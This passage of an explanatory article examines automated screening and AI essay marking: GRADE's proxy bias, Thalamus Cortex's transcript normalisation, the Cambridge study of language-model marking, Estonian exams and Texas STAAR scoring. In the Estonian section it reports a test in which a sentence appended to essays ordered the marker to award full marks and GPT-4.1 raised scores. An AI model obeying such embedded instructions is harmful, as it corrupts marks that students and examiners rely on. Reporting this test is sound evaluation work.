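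The records would not have shown how carefully reviewers checked GRADE's scores either. Each file included the score and the application's two strongest and two weakest attributes. The software identified these by replacing one attribute at a time with other applicants' values and measuring how much the predicted chance of admission changed. An outsider could therefore see a good deal about why the model gave a low score. But reviewers who agreed with the score did not have to enter their own, so a careful four-minute check could leave the same record as a glance at the number.

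The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 but didn't say so publicly until that December. Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics in California, criticised it on Twitter the day before its creators were due to give a talk at the University of Maryland. According to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), the department tweeted during the talk that it had phased GRADE out because such systems can encode bias. A university spokesperson later said that changes in data and software had made it hard to maintain, and both reasons may be true. The university declined to say whether it had told applicants about the software.

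### How a model can penalise a group it never sees

GRADE did not use sex or ethnicity. In a separate experiment, its creators, Waters and Miikkulainen, added both as features, and both got a weight of zero. They took this as a sign that the department admitted people on academic merit. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that other features could act as proxies, or stand-ins, for race and sex, and that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities.

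An invented example shows how both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, all equally able, and 200 of the women attended women's colleges. The committee has a low opinion of those colleges and admits 15% of their graduates and 30% of all other applicants. It never considers an applicant's sex.

| Applicants | Number | Past admissions | Chance predicted by the model |
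|---|---|---|---|
| Men from mixed colleges | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Women from mixed colleges | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Women from women's colleges | 200 | 30 | 15% |

Let $c$ be 1 for a women's college and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Ignoring the penalty on weights, the model that best fits these decisions is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.85 - 0.89\,c + 0\,s.$$

The weight on sex is zero because sex does not improve the prediction once the model includes the applicant's college. Yet women's average chance is 24% and men's is 30%, although they are equally able, and deleting $s$ from the model does not change these averages.

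A cut-off makes this worse. If the office gives a full review only to applicants with a predicted chance above 20%, every man gets one but 200 of the 500 women do not. A gap of six percentage points in the average predicted chance becomes a gap of 40 points in the share who get a full review.

The zero-weight experiment is still some evidence against strong, direct discrimination of the kind at St George's. If the committee had marked women down regardless of where they had studied, sex would have helped to predict its decisions, and the model would probably have given it a weight. The experiment provides little evidence about weaker discrimination, because the penalty can push a small effect to zero, and it cannot detect bias that works through a college's reputation or the wording of a letter. Comparing GRADE's scores across groups would have been a more direct check. Manish Raghavan, a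 computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have done it.

A gap between groups would not have been conclusive by itself, since the groups might differ in preparation. The department would also have had to check whether the features responsible for the gap predicted success in the doctorate. GRADE could not show this because it was trained on the committee's admission decisions, not on how the admitted students did.

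Reviewers could not easily have caught a proxy by checking individual files, because each low score for a graduate of a little-known college might look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many files. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, said that knowing the algorithm had rated someone low would influence a reader's opinion. Experiments on people who review biased recommendations give some evidence of how strong that effect is.

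### Cortex: staff choose the filters, software supplies the data

An admissions office can avoid copying its past decisions by having its staff state what they want. American hospitals face this choice when they recruit residents, the new doctors who train with them after medical school. Most applications come through ERAS, a service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Since July 2025, every programme that uses ERAS has had free access to Cortex, a screening platform made by the company Thalamus. The AAMC, which partners with Thalamus on Cortex, says the platform cuts screening time by 50% on average.

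Programme staff keep much of the control. Thalamus' *Is Your ERAS Program Cortex-Ready?* tells them to finalise their scorecards and set up their workflows as the season's applications start arriving, which lets a director decide what readers should score. Thalamus' *Cortex Application Screening* says staff can also hide any category of information from readers, including names and photographs. At St George's, hiding names would have removed one of the two clues to race but left the other, place of birth. A residency application also names the medical school, which can act as a proxy even when the reader knows nothing else about the applicant.

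Before the director's criteria apply, the software converts scanned documents to text and extracts the information that readers will see. It also standardises grades, because medical schools grade differently. Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2024) describes how Cortex does this for core clerkships, the hospital placements that students do in subjects such as surgery. A language model matches course names and grade distributions from different schools, and each grade then gets a percentile rank. Thalamus says one advantage is that staff can analyse grades without going through the transcript by hand.

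In early October 2025, soon after the season opened, Thalamus responded to complaints about the clerkship grades shown in Cortex with an open letter, *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025). Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* attributes the low accuracy of many transcripts mainly to trouble converting the source documents to text. The company had found numerous bad cases before the season, withheld those grades and told users to read the original transcripts. As new transcripts came in, it ran further automatic checks, reviewed a sample by hand and removed transcripts with known errors.

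Withholding a doubtful grade is the right response because a blank, unlike a wrong grade, prompts the reader to open the transcript. But removing an error from the display does not undo a decision a programme has already made. A director who had filtered applicants in the first days of the season would have had to run the filter again.

Thalamus gives Cortex's accuracy as more than 95%, but the significance of that figure depends on what it counts. If 95% were the chance that any one grade is right, and an applicant had six clerkship grades with independent errors, the chance of a completely correct record would be $0.95^6$, or about 74%, so about one applicant in four would have at least one wrong grade. Errors probably cluster in badly scanned documents, so fewer applicants would be affected but some of them would have several wrong grades. The company's update also uses two more informative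 measures, precision (the share of extracted grades that are correct) and recall (the share of grades on the transcript that the software extracted). All of these measures are averages, so the director cannot use them to determine whether a particular applicant's grades are correct.

A director might choose every filter personally and ask to see only applicants above the 75th percentile in surgery. If the software misreads a poor grade as a good one, a careful reader may notice that the transcript contradicts it. But if the software misreads a good grade as a poor one, the applicant is left off the list and nobody opens the file. The director is in much the same position as the interviewers at St George's, who met only the applicants the program had passed.

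Doctors apply to many programmes at once, so an error in a shared tool can also spread further than a careless reader's. If the programmes all take the grade from the same software, one mistake can affect the applicant at every one of them, whereas a mistake by someone reading the transcript at one hospital affects only the application there.

Even with perfect data, a director who uses the filter to choose the better students may unknowingly exclude an entire school. Suppose one school gives its top grade, honours, to 15% of students and another gives it to 60%. A common way to calculate percentiles places everyone with the same grade at the middle of their group, so honours is at about the 92nd percentile at the first school and the 70th at the second. A filter at the 75th percentile then removes every student at the second school, including the best one. Cortex's own formula may place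 them differently, but no formula can recover a distinction that the school never recorded.

### Hurried readers and written filters

It is fairer to compare these systems with existing admissions practice than with an ideal reader who gives every application half an hour. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, who study machine learning as a way of sorting university applications, note that American admissions offices have long used standardised test scores to divide large pools into manageable groups. That method is also crude, and it brings in any bias in the tests and in who takes them. Individual judgement has problems too. St George's panel was discriminating before it had a computer, and a tired reader with 60 files to finish may apply a private rule about grades or famous universities without telling anyone.

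People can at least test a written filter before it affects anyone. A director can run it on last year's applicants and see which current residents it would have excluded, or change one field in an application, as Collier did, and see whether the result changes. To test human readers the same way, a researcher would have to send them matched applications and rely on them not noticing the match.

The simplest way to check whether a filter wrongly excludes applicants is to read a random sample of the files it rejected. If it removes 800 applicants and 5% of them deserved an interview, a random sample of 40 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of those who did. At 20 minutes a file, reading the sample would take about 13 hours, compared with more than 260 for all 800. The reader should work from the original transcript and not know that the filter had rejected the applicant. A director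 would need a larger sample to find out whether the filter was harder on a particular group, such as graduates of foreign medical schools.

Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to them. The commission recommended identifying ethnic minorities on application forms, because without this nobody could compare applicants with entrants, though Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities meant identifying them. Britain's central admissions services began recording the ethnicity of home applicants in about 1990. Cortex's option to hide names and photographs is compatible with recording ethnicity, provided someone other than the readers keeps the information and uses it to check who was selected.

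## The Cambridge study: language models marking essays against written criteria

An admissions director can write a filter as a number, but universities describe a good essay in words such as "excellent" and "clearly argued", which the marker has to interpret. In 2026, researchers from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities tested how well language models do this and published the results in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*.

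For the study, 125 students volunteered 761 psychology essays that staff had already marked for their degrees. British universities mark essays out of 100 and group the marks into classes. A First is 70 or more, an upper second 60–69, a lower second 50–59 and a Third 40–49, and anything lower fails. Three models marked every essay: Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. The models were given no marked examples, and their marks did not count towards anyone's degree.

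Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, the team's full paper, explain how they chose the instructions. They varied three things:

- **Criteria:** none, a one-line description of each class, or the university's full rubric.
- **Calibration:** none, the share of essays that usually fall in each class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to squeeze marks into the middle.
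- **Strategy:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion and then combine the judgements, or pick a class and then a mark within it.

This makes 27 sets of instructions. For each model, the team tried all 27 on 153 essays, then tested the set that gave the smallest errors on the other 608. It ran the models in March 2026 and has not tested any released since. It chose a smaller Google model because of rate limits on the larger ones.

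### How often the models awarded the right class

The table shows how often the three models' combined mark fell in the same class as the human mark. The last column gives the result for a baseline that assigns every essay an upper second.

| University | Essays tested | Same class as the human mark | Average gap in marks | Same class if every essay gets an upper second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 63% | 5.2 | 53% |
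| Nottingham | 138 | 53% | 5.2 | about 50% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 35% | 8.3 | 36% |

(The Nottingham figure in the last column comes from the smaller set of essays that the team used to choose instructions. OpRaise's summary gives the range of agreement as 35% to 65%, but its own table stops at 63%.)

At Manchester Metropolitan, the models were no better at awarding classes than a marker who gave every essay the same class without reading it. Their marks did reflect some differences in quality, because they ranked the essays in an order that correlated with the human order at 0.39, whereas giving every essay the same class produces no ranking. But a correlation of 0.39 is far too weak for the marks to be used to decide anyone's degree.

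The mix of grades explains little of the difference between universities. Manchester Metropolitan had more very good and very bad essays, which the models marked least accurately. But when Corsi and colleagues calculated the errors as if the universities had the same mix of grades, the mix accounted for only about 0.4 of the 3.1-mark difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Among essays that staff had placed in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments also differed, since Cambridge's were all exam essays and Manchester Metropolitan's included research reports and case studies, but the type of assignment did not predict the size of the errors within a university. Another possible explanation is that the human marks were less consistent at one university than at another.

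### The missing second marker

The study cannot test that possibility, because each essay has one official mark and nobody marked the essays again independently. How often two lecturers would have agreed is therefore unknown. The models' 35% would be nearly as good as a second lecturer's result if two Manchester Metropolitan lecturers would have chosen the same class 40% of the time, but far worse if they would have agreed 80% of the time.

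Corsi and colleagues rely on older research, including Dracup's 1997 study of a psychology degree, in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. The best model at Cambridge reached 0.67, which is within that range, and the best models at the other two universities fell just below it. But the range is so wide that we can conclude little from a score within it. The team has released all the human and machine marks, so outsiders can recalculate every agreement figure, but they can't judge which mark was right for any essay because the essays belong to the students and could not be released.

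Language models can look much better when two people have marked each essay. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) covers English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. The models agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other, so they probably tracked what the examiners had in common about as well as a single examiner does. The benchmark tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, among others, which are newer than the models in the Cambridge study. It had only eight English questions, so the result is imprecise, but it is good evidence against a general claim that language models cannot mark essays.

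Human marks can also be unreliable in national exams. In Estonia, two people mark each school-leaving essay without seeing the other's score, and a third reads it if the scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* that 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third reading in 2024. Only 96 students appealed that year, and 60% of the appeals led to a higher score.

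### Marks pulled towards the middle

All three models in the Cambridge study gave middling marks to essays of every quality. Their combined mark was on average 11.9 marks below the staff mark for Firsts and 11.6 above it for essays that staff had marked below 50. When staff marked two essays 10 marks apart, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do while the averages look fine. Suppose staff give five essays an average of 62, and the machine keeps only 30% of each essay's distance from that average:

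$$m = 62 + 0.3\,(h - 62),$$

where $h$ is the human mark and $m$ the machine's.

| Human mark | Class | Machine mark | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Third | 57.8 | Lower second |
| 56 | Lower second | 60.2 | Upper second |
| 62 | Upper second | 62.0 | Upper second |
| 66 | Upper second | 63.2 | Upper second |
| 78 | First | 66.8 | Upper second |

The machine's average is also 62, it puts the essays in the right order, and its marks correlate perfectly with the human marks. Yet three of the five students get the wrong class. Under this formula an essay would need a human mark of 89 to get a First, and nobody could fail, because even an essay worth 0 would get 43. Real models' marks scatter around the line, so some essays do get Firsts, but these are not always the essays that human markers would give a First.

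This makes the errors hard to catch by checking borderline cases. At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined mark for Firsts was on average 13.8 marks too low, so an essay worth 76 might be given 62. An exam board that re-read only essays with machine marks between 68 and 72 would miss it.

Some of the pull towards the middle may come from errors in the human marks. If a marker gives an essay 78, the chances are that the essay was good and also that the marker was a little generous. A perfect second marker would therefore tend to give it less than 78, and would tend to give more to an essay with a very low mark. Suppose the human mark is $h = t + e$, where $t$ is the mark the essay deserves and $e$ is an unrelated error. If a perfect marker gave every essay $t$, the slope of those marks against $h$ would be

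$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(t)}{\mathrm{var}(t) + \mathrm{var}(e)},$$

which is also the correlation between two human markers who make errors of that size. With a correlation of 0.6, even perfect marks would seem to shrink a 10-mark difference to 6. At the bottom of the published range it would shrink to 4.7. The models shrank it to 3 or less, so human error probably explains part of the effect but not all of it.

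The team's method of choosing instructions may also have contributed. The team picked the instructions that produced the smallest squared errors, and an unsure marker can keep those errors small by giving marks near the average.

Sunkavalli, whose audit of 12 models came up in the discussion of agreement measures, used four sets of English essays with scores from two trained raters. To avoid the problem of human error, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one rater's score and compared the models with the other rater. The models pulled scores towards the middle on two of the sets. They showed no such effect on another set and the opposite effect on the last, which had long narrative essays. So the pull towards the middle is real and common, but an institution has to check whether it occurs with its own essays.

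In a smaller study, researchers asked two versions of ChatGPT to mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports that ChatGPT again gave weak essays higher marks than people had, and strong essays lower ones. For one essay, the human and machine marks differed by 40. On average, ChatGPT's overall marks were closer to the human marks than its marks for the separate criteria were. Errors in opposite directions on those criteria could cancel out in the total.

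Telling the models to use the whole scale improved none of the three in the Cambridge study and made Claude slightly less accurate. Stretching the marks afterwards would work perfectly in the invented example, where squeezing is the only error, but with real marks it stretches every other error as well. To match the spread of human marks at Cambridge, Corsi and colleagues had to multiply distances from the average by 2.11, which turns an unrelated error of 3 marks into one of more than 6. Adding a constant to Claude's marks reduced its average error, but stretching them as well made it worse by 0.87 marks.

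### Length, vocabulary and complicated sentences

OpRaise also found that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary, had more complex sentences or contained more words linking ideas. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), describes this as rewarding "style over substance", but the full results are less clear-cut.

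The team measured 33 features of each essay and combined them into six broader measures. With university included as a predictor, these explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. The measure combining length and density of information was the strongest predictor of both, and rich vocabulary also predicted both. The only clear difference was in complex sentences, which were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable relationship with human marks.

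Part of the gap between 38.5% and 11.1% could again come from human inconsistency, since nothing in the text can predict a marker's random errors. The better essays may also happen to be longer and richer in vocabulary. The result for complex sentences is harder to explain in these ways, and settling the question would require a rewriting test like the one suggested for the graphics exam.

Karjus and colleagues found a more extreme case in Estonia of a model favouring a particular kind of essay. They had GPT-4.1 write 20 school-leaving essays, using guidance based on the public rubric, and then mark them. It gave 19 of them full marks. Human markers had given full marks only nine times across 764 student essays, each marked twice. GPT-4.1's essays may have been excellent, since it wrote to the rubric and without exam pressure. But it was marking its own work, and no person marked those essays.

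### When several models agree

The three models came from different companies but mostly made the same mistakes, so averaging their marks cancelled out less of the error than the Cambridge team had hoped. At least two of the three chose the same class for over 99% of essays, and all three did so for 56%. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. Averaging was no more accurate than using the best single model for each university, although it didn't require knowing which model that was.

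Corsi and colleagues conclude that a panel of models can make a shared bias look like confirmation. That worry is reasonable, but in some cases the models may have agreed because they were right and the human mark was wrong. If a tired lecturer gave a good essay 55 and all three models gave it 65, the study would count three errors in the same direction. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with staff. This fits either explanation, and only a second human mark could distinguish between them.

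A university cannot rely on a second model to find the first one's mistakes. The models' confidence in their marks did not help find them either, and the team left it out of the analysis. Claude and Gemini each gave almost the same marks on every run, so repeating the marking would not reveal their errors. GPT-5.4 was less consistent, and about 13% of the essays it marked changed class at least once over five runs.

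One use OpRaise suggests is for a lecturer and a model to mark separately, with a person reviewing large differences. Its advisory board insisted that people keep the final say over marks and interpret disagreements themselves rather than let the software settle them. But if every difference in class triggered a review, staff would have to review 37% of the Cambridge essays and 65% of those from Manchester Metropolitan, after marking all of them once. Reviewing only larger differences would save time but let more wrong classes through.

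Colleges that have tried AI marking tools also report that people find it hard to stay properly involved. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* describes pilots that Jisc, which supports technology in education, ran at 38 British colleges and universities. Participants found that marking in parallel with the software made it easier to keep a person in the loop, but this means the person still does the marking.

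### Harsh models, lenient models and new versions

Besides compressing the range of marks, a model can mark too harshly or too leniently overall. In the Cambridge study, the models' marks were on average between 0.8 and 4.2 too low, depending on the model and university. ChatGPT's marks were too high in all but one of the bioscience comparisons. In Estonia, GPT-4.1 gave final-year pupils 4.7 points too many out of 27, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ninth-graders 3.7 too few. Telling GPT-4.1 to be stricter only reduced the excess to 4.3 points.

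People differ in harshness too, but Sunkavalli found that two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the harshest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. Part of this contrast arises because a group of 11 is more likely than a pair to include an outlier. After allowing for that, the models' harshness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

This matters most when there is a pass mark. Sunkavalli set one at 600 out of 1,000 for the Brazilian essays and applied it to scores from Nova Lite, a cheap Amazon model. Of all the essays, 56% passed on their human scores but failed on the model's. Calibrating the model against 100 human-scored essays cut these wrongful fails to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

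Calibration also stops being valid when the model changes. The 133-point shift mentioned earlier was a drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so a school that switched between two year groups would have seen scores fall sharply even if the essays were just as good. Sonnet 4.6 was also among the harshest models on the GCSE essays, while the newer Opus 4.8 was close to neutral. A school can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of human-scored essays and marking them with both versions before it switches. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, and the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100.

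### Bias that nobody wrote into the criteria

Johnson and Zhang, researchers at the American testing organisation ETS, found that GPT-4o's scores for Asian American students were lower, relative to human scores, than its scores for other groups. The finding may not hold for current models.

More recent evidence concerns comments on essays rather than marks. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing*, reports an experiment by Mei Tan and Lena Phalen, doctoral researchers at Stanford, with 600 persuasive essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. They asked four models for feedback, first with no information about the writer and then with randomly assigned descriptions of the writer's race, gender, achievement, disability or fluency in English. In one example, the same essay got advice on handling counterarguments when the student was described as high-achieving, but spelling corrections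 and a rewritten sentence when the student was described as struggling. None of the models, which included GPT-4o, was new, and a model that changes its comments might still give the same marks. Even so, schools have little reason to tell marking software who wrote an essay.

Hiding the writer's identity still leaves clues in the writing. The Cambridge team removed identifying details, but the models still favoured complex sentences, which some groups may use more than others. Corsi and colleagues raise this concern, but they compare universities, not groups of students.

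The pull towards the middle can also look like a reaction to ethnicity. If staff marks average 60 for one group and 66 for another, a machine following the formula in the earlier example would give averages of 61.4 and 63.2. The stronger group would lose 2.8 marks and the weaker one would gain 1.4, although the formula doesn't use group membership. Something similar could have contributed to the GPT-4o result if the Asian American students had above-average human scores. The students would lose marks either way, but the remedy would differ. A tester can get closer to the cause by comparing students from different groups who have the same human mark, ideally averaged over several markers.

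### Tasks that suit the machine

GPT-5-mini's scores agreed closely with people's in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on whether AI helps less-educated people more at work. In the experiment, 1,174 adults in Argentina replied to an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. GPT-5-mini scored the replies ten times against a detailed list of criteria, including up to two points for each of three questions about the problem and one for a solution that addressed the cause, and the researchers averaged the scores. Two economics students then scored a tenth of the replies without knowing who had had help from AI, and their scores all correlated with the model's at above 0.9.

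The task favoured the machine in several ways. Everything needed for a good answer was in the email and an attached report, so the scorer could check a reply against known facts. An original argument about psychology has no such list of facts behind it. The replies probably also varied more in quality than university essays do, because some people struggled alone while others pasted in an answer from an AI assistant. Wide variation makes high correlations easier. If two markers each make errors with a standard deviation of 5 marks, their correlation is 0.5 when the true quality of the work has a standard deviation of 5, and 0.9 when it has a standard deviation of 15:

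$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 5^2} = 0.5, \qquad \frac{15^2}{15^2 + 5^2} = 0.9.$$

The markers are equally good in both cases. The study could also tolerate more error because it was meant to compare group averages, in which many individual errors cancel out. A student gets only one mark, so any error in it remains.

The Estonian study falls between the two. Karjus and colleagues used 1,545 essays from a trial of the national exams and asked five models to score nine criteria separately, each from 0 to 3. They conclude that the models' scores were always within the human range, but their table shows this for only 36% to 68% of total scores, depending on the model and school year. The range was also generous, because it ran from the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones. Even so, the best models were off by an average of about 2.7 points out of 27 for the younger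 pupils, a respectable result in a language with around 900,000 native speakers.

For punctuation, spelling and formatting, the Estonian team got closer to the human scores with older error-counting software and a statistical model trained on human marks than with language models. This is partly because that software could give fractions of a point, but the result also makes sense because the software is built to count errors such as missing commas. The language models' advantage is in judging the argument and use of sources, which no program can reliably assess by counting.

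Language models can also be swayed by instructions written into an essay, unlike a program that counts commas. The team added a sentence to the end of 100 essays ordering the marker to give full marks, and GPT-4.1 raised the scores by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. Any person who read to the end would have noticed the added sentence. Better instructions to the model might stop this trick, but the team did not test any defence.

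### What more detailed criteria can fix

In the Cambridge study, giving the three models the university's full rubric did not improve their marking. Claude and GPT did about as well without any rubric, and Gemini's average error rose by 1.26 marks when it had the full one. Telling the models what share of essays usually fell in each class helped more, reducing Claude's and Gemini's average errors by nearly half a mark.

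Participants in the Jisc pilots had the opposite impression, that the tools were more accurate and consistent when staff had written down clearly what they expected. These findings are compatible if results depend on the content of the criteria rather than their number. In Cambridge's short descriptions, a First requires "excellent range and command of material", while an upper second requires "good knowledge". A model can interpret these phrases, but they don't specify where good ends and excellent begins. Lecturers learn that from years of marking and from arguing with colleagues. The shares of essays in each class gave the models at least some information about where the boundaries fell. The bioscience researchers make a similar point and suggest describing each range of marks in distinct terms instead of relying on words such as "good" and "outstanding".

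The Argentine scoring list leaves much less room for interpretation. Two readers can usually agree on whether a reply identifies the cause of the problem. But the list's detail may have mattered less than the task. An independent researcher who had only the basic scoring plan had a model write its own rubric, and the resulting scores still correlated with the original scores at above 0.9. When a model instead compared replies in pairs, the correlation was 0.78.

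Splitting up the criteria can also reduce the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the scores for its separate qualities. Sunkavalli found that asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved this effect in a group of cheap models. There was no good evidence that the effect was stronger in the models than in trained people. Separate requests cost more, but they give a reviewer scores that are a little more independent of one another.

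A department could rewrite its essay criteria along Argentine lines, with a point for each study cited and each objection answered. Its marks would probably become more consistent and easier to defend on appeal, since a reviewer could point to the missing objection. But a student with a good argument that nobody had foreseen might earn few points, like the pupil who wrote "merchants" where Edgenuity's list had "trade". To reward that argument, the department has to leave some of the criteria open to judgement, and a model that marks the essay will then apply its own interpretation of "excellent". A lecturer who reads the essay before seeing the model's mark can still disagree with that interpretation.

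## Texas state tests: a scoring engine with people checking part of its work

Human scorers on the Texas state tests also read answers without seeing the machine's score, but they read only about a quarter of them. Since December 2023, a scoring engine has given the first score to every short written answer and essay in English on these tests, which are called STAAR (State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness). People still score all the Spanish tests, and the engine does not score the typed words and phrases that experts reviewed in September 2026.

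A few points on an essay can keep a student out of a remedial class, and STAAR results largely determine each school's A-to-F rating. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026) reports that low ratings can lead to school closures or state intervention. Six districts were due to spend the 2026–27 school year under state control because of repeated failing ratings. Three shorter tests are due to replace STAAR in 2027–28.

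### From human-scored answers to a reported score

People exercise judgement before the engine scores anything. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes meetings at which educators choose trial answers that clearly illustrate each score. Human scorers train on these answers and must pass a qualifying set. To train the engine, the agency gathered 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

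The engine learns to predict the human scores. It measures things like spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with features connected with meaning. An essay can earn up to three points for ideas and two for conventions such as grammar, and the reported score adds two readers' scores together, so the maximum is 10. To imitate this, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, trained one model to predict the first reader's score and another to predict the second's. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the chances that the two models give to each possible score, the chance of a combined score $s$ is

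$$P(s) = \sum_i P_1(i)\,P_2(s - i),$$

and the engine reports the most likely total. For example, if both models are split evenly between 1 and 2 for ideas, a total of 3 has a 50% chance, and 2 and 4 have 25% each. The engine reports a 3, which counts exactly as much as a 3 with a 99% chance behind it.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on 9.7 million answers to the reading tests, shows how many of them went to people:

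| Route | Short answers | Essays | Who set the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic zero | 1.8% | 10.0% | A rule |
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% | People |
| Unusual wording or scores | 1.6% | 3.7% | Expert scorers |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | People |
| Everything else | 70.5% | 60.8% | The engine |

Overall, people set 28.2% of the final scores. The engine set the other 71.8%, if the automatic zeros count as engine scores. A human score always replaces the engine's.

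The low-confidence rule flags the bottom tenth of answers, but more than a tenth were flagged in total because two versions of the engine applied the rule. Soon after testing ended, the contractor retrained the engine on some of that spring's human scores and rescored every answer. People then scored every answer that either version had flagged.

No person reads the essays that automatically receive a zero. In spring 2024 there were about 320,000 of them, mostly essays that had eight words or fewer or whose text was 80% an exact match with the passage or the instructions. Most probably deserved a zero. But a 300-word essay that is 80% copied still contains about 60 of the student's own words, whereas human scorers have a code for answers with no original writing. The random check cannot find wrongly given zeros because it covers only the answers that got past these rules. Reading a random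 1% of the zeros, about 3,200 essays, would show how often they are wrong. In 2023 the agency said that answers with "condition codes" went to human scorers, which gave the impression that people would see these essays. In practice, three of the nine codes led to a person and six to a zero.

The engine did well by the usual standard on answers that people also scored. In the random check, it gave short answers the same score as a person 87.1% of the time, while two people agreed 84.8% of the time. Essays were harder to score, and on the 0-to-6 scale for ideas, the engine matched the human total on 49% to 59% of them, depending on the grade. It was off by two points or more on about one essay in ten. Outsiders can use these tables to test the engine question by question, but not to work out why a particular student got a particular score.

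### What a confidence flag misses

The engine's confidence comes from a separate statistical model, which predicts whether the engine's score will match the human one. The contractor fitted this model to answers that had both scores, so it is better founded than a language model's stated confidence, which Williamson found to be a poor guide. It still can't flag an answer that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence.

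Imagine that the state sends a person every answer with less than a 60% predicted chance of a match, and that three students answer a two-point question about a story:

| Answer | Engine's score | Predicted chance of a match | Score deserved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right idea, with thin evidence | 1 | 52% | 2 | A person corrects it |
| Fluent and full of words from the story, but misreads the ending | 2 | 94% | 0 | The error stands |
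| Right idea, expressed in an unusual way | 0 | 91% | 2 | The error stands |

The second and third errors are worse, and a person would probably spot both quickly. But a person sees either answer only if the random check picks it.

The 2024 data show how often this might happen. These are average rates of exact agreement for the eight two-point questions:

| | Random check | Low-confidence answers |
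|---|---|---|
| Engine and human scorer | 78.5% | 60.4% |
| Two human scorers | 75.8% | 69.4% |

The flag finds answers that the engine scores badly. Agreement between people also falls on these answers, but only by about a third as much as the engine's.

The low-confidence flag misses most of the disagreements between the engine and human scorers, though. Out of 1,000 two-point answers, they would disagree on about 215. Roughly 200 of the 1,000 answers would be flagged, and these would account for about 79 of the disagreements. The other 136, nearly two-thirds, would be on unflagged answers. Many would be differences of opinion rather than errors by the engine, since two people would disagree on about 240 of the same 1,000 answers.

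Two details of the design weaken the flag. It picks out the lowest tenth of answers to each question, so it flags about as many answers to a question that the engine scores badly as to one that it scores well. The answers used for retraining, which also shaped the confidence model, were mainly ones on which two human scorers had agreed, so the model had few examples of disputed answers.

The random check partly makes up for this. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine stops matching human scores closely enough. This should catch a fault that affects many answers to one question. But if the engine confidently misscores a single answer, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that the check will send that answer to a person.

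### The rise in zeros and the lawsuit

Texas first used the engine on exams in December 2023. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, reported that about eight in ten written answers on the second high-school English exam scored zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring. The Texas Education Agency replied that many of the December students were retaking the exam. Its slides also point out that the state had redesigned the essays and their scoring criteria. The redesign may explain a difference from 2022, but not this one, because the spring 2023 exam already had the new format.

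Retakers could account for much of the jump, since most had done badly before. Having people score the same answers would test this. The random check did so for spring 2024, and the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did in all eight grades. In grade five, people gave zero to 47% of the essays and the engine to 38%. On the second high-school English exam, the figures were 23% and 21%. These figures exclude automatic zeros, which went to another 9% of essays on that exam, and cover different students from those in December. Even so, they are good evidence that the engine was not generally harsher than human scorers.

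More than 30 districts sued over the test in 2024. According to Defender Network, they claimed, among other things, that automated scoring had hurt Black students more than others. In the spring 2024 check, the engine's average scores for Black students were within 0.03 standard deviations of the human averages on every type of question. So the engine does not seem to have scored Black students lower than human scorers did, though it could have copied any bias in the human scores it was trained on.

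A county court blocked the release of the school ratings, but the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision in July 2025 in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The districts had pointed out that many scores rose when people rescored them. Chief Justice Scott Brister answered that rescoring shows whether a person and the engine agreed, but not necessarily which was right, in a passage quoted in Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

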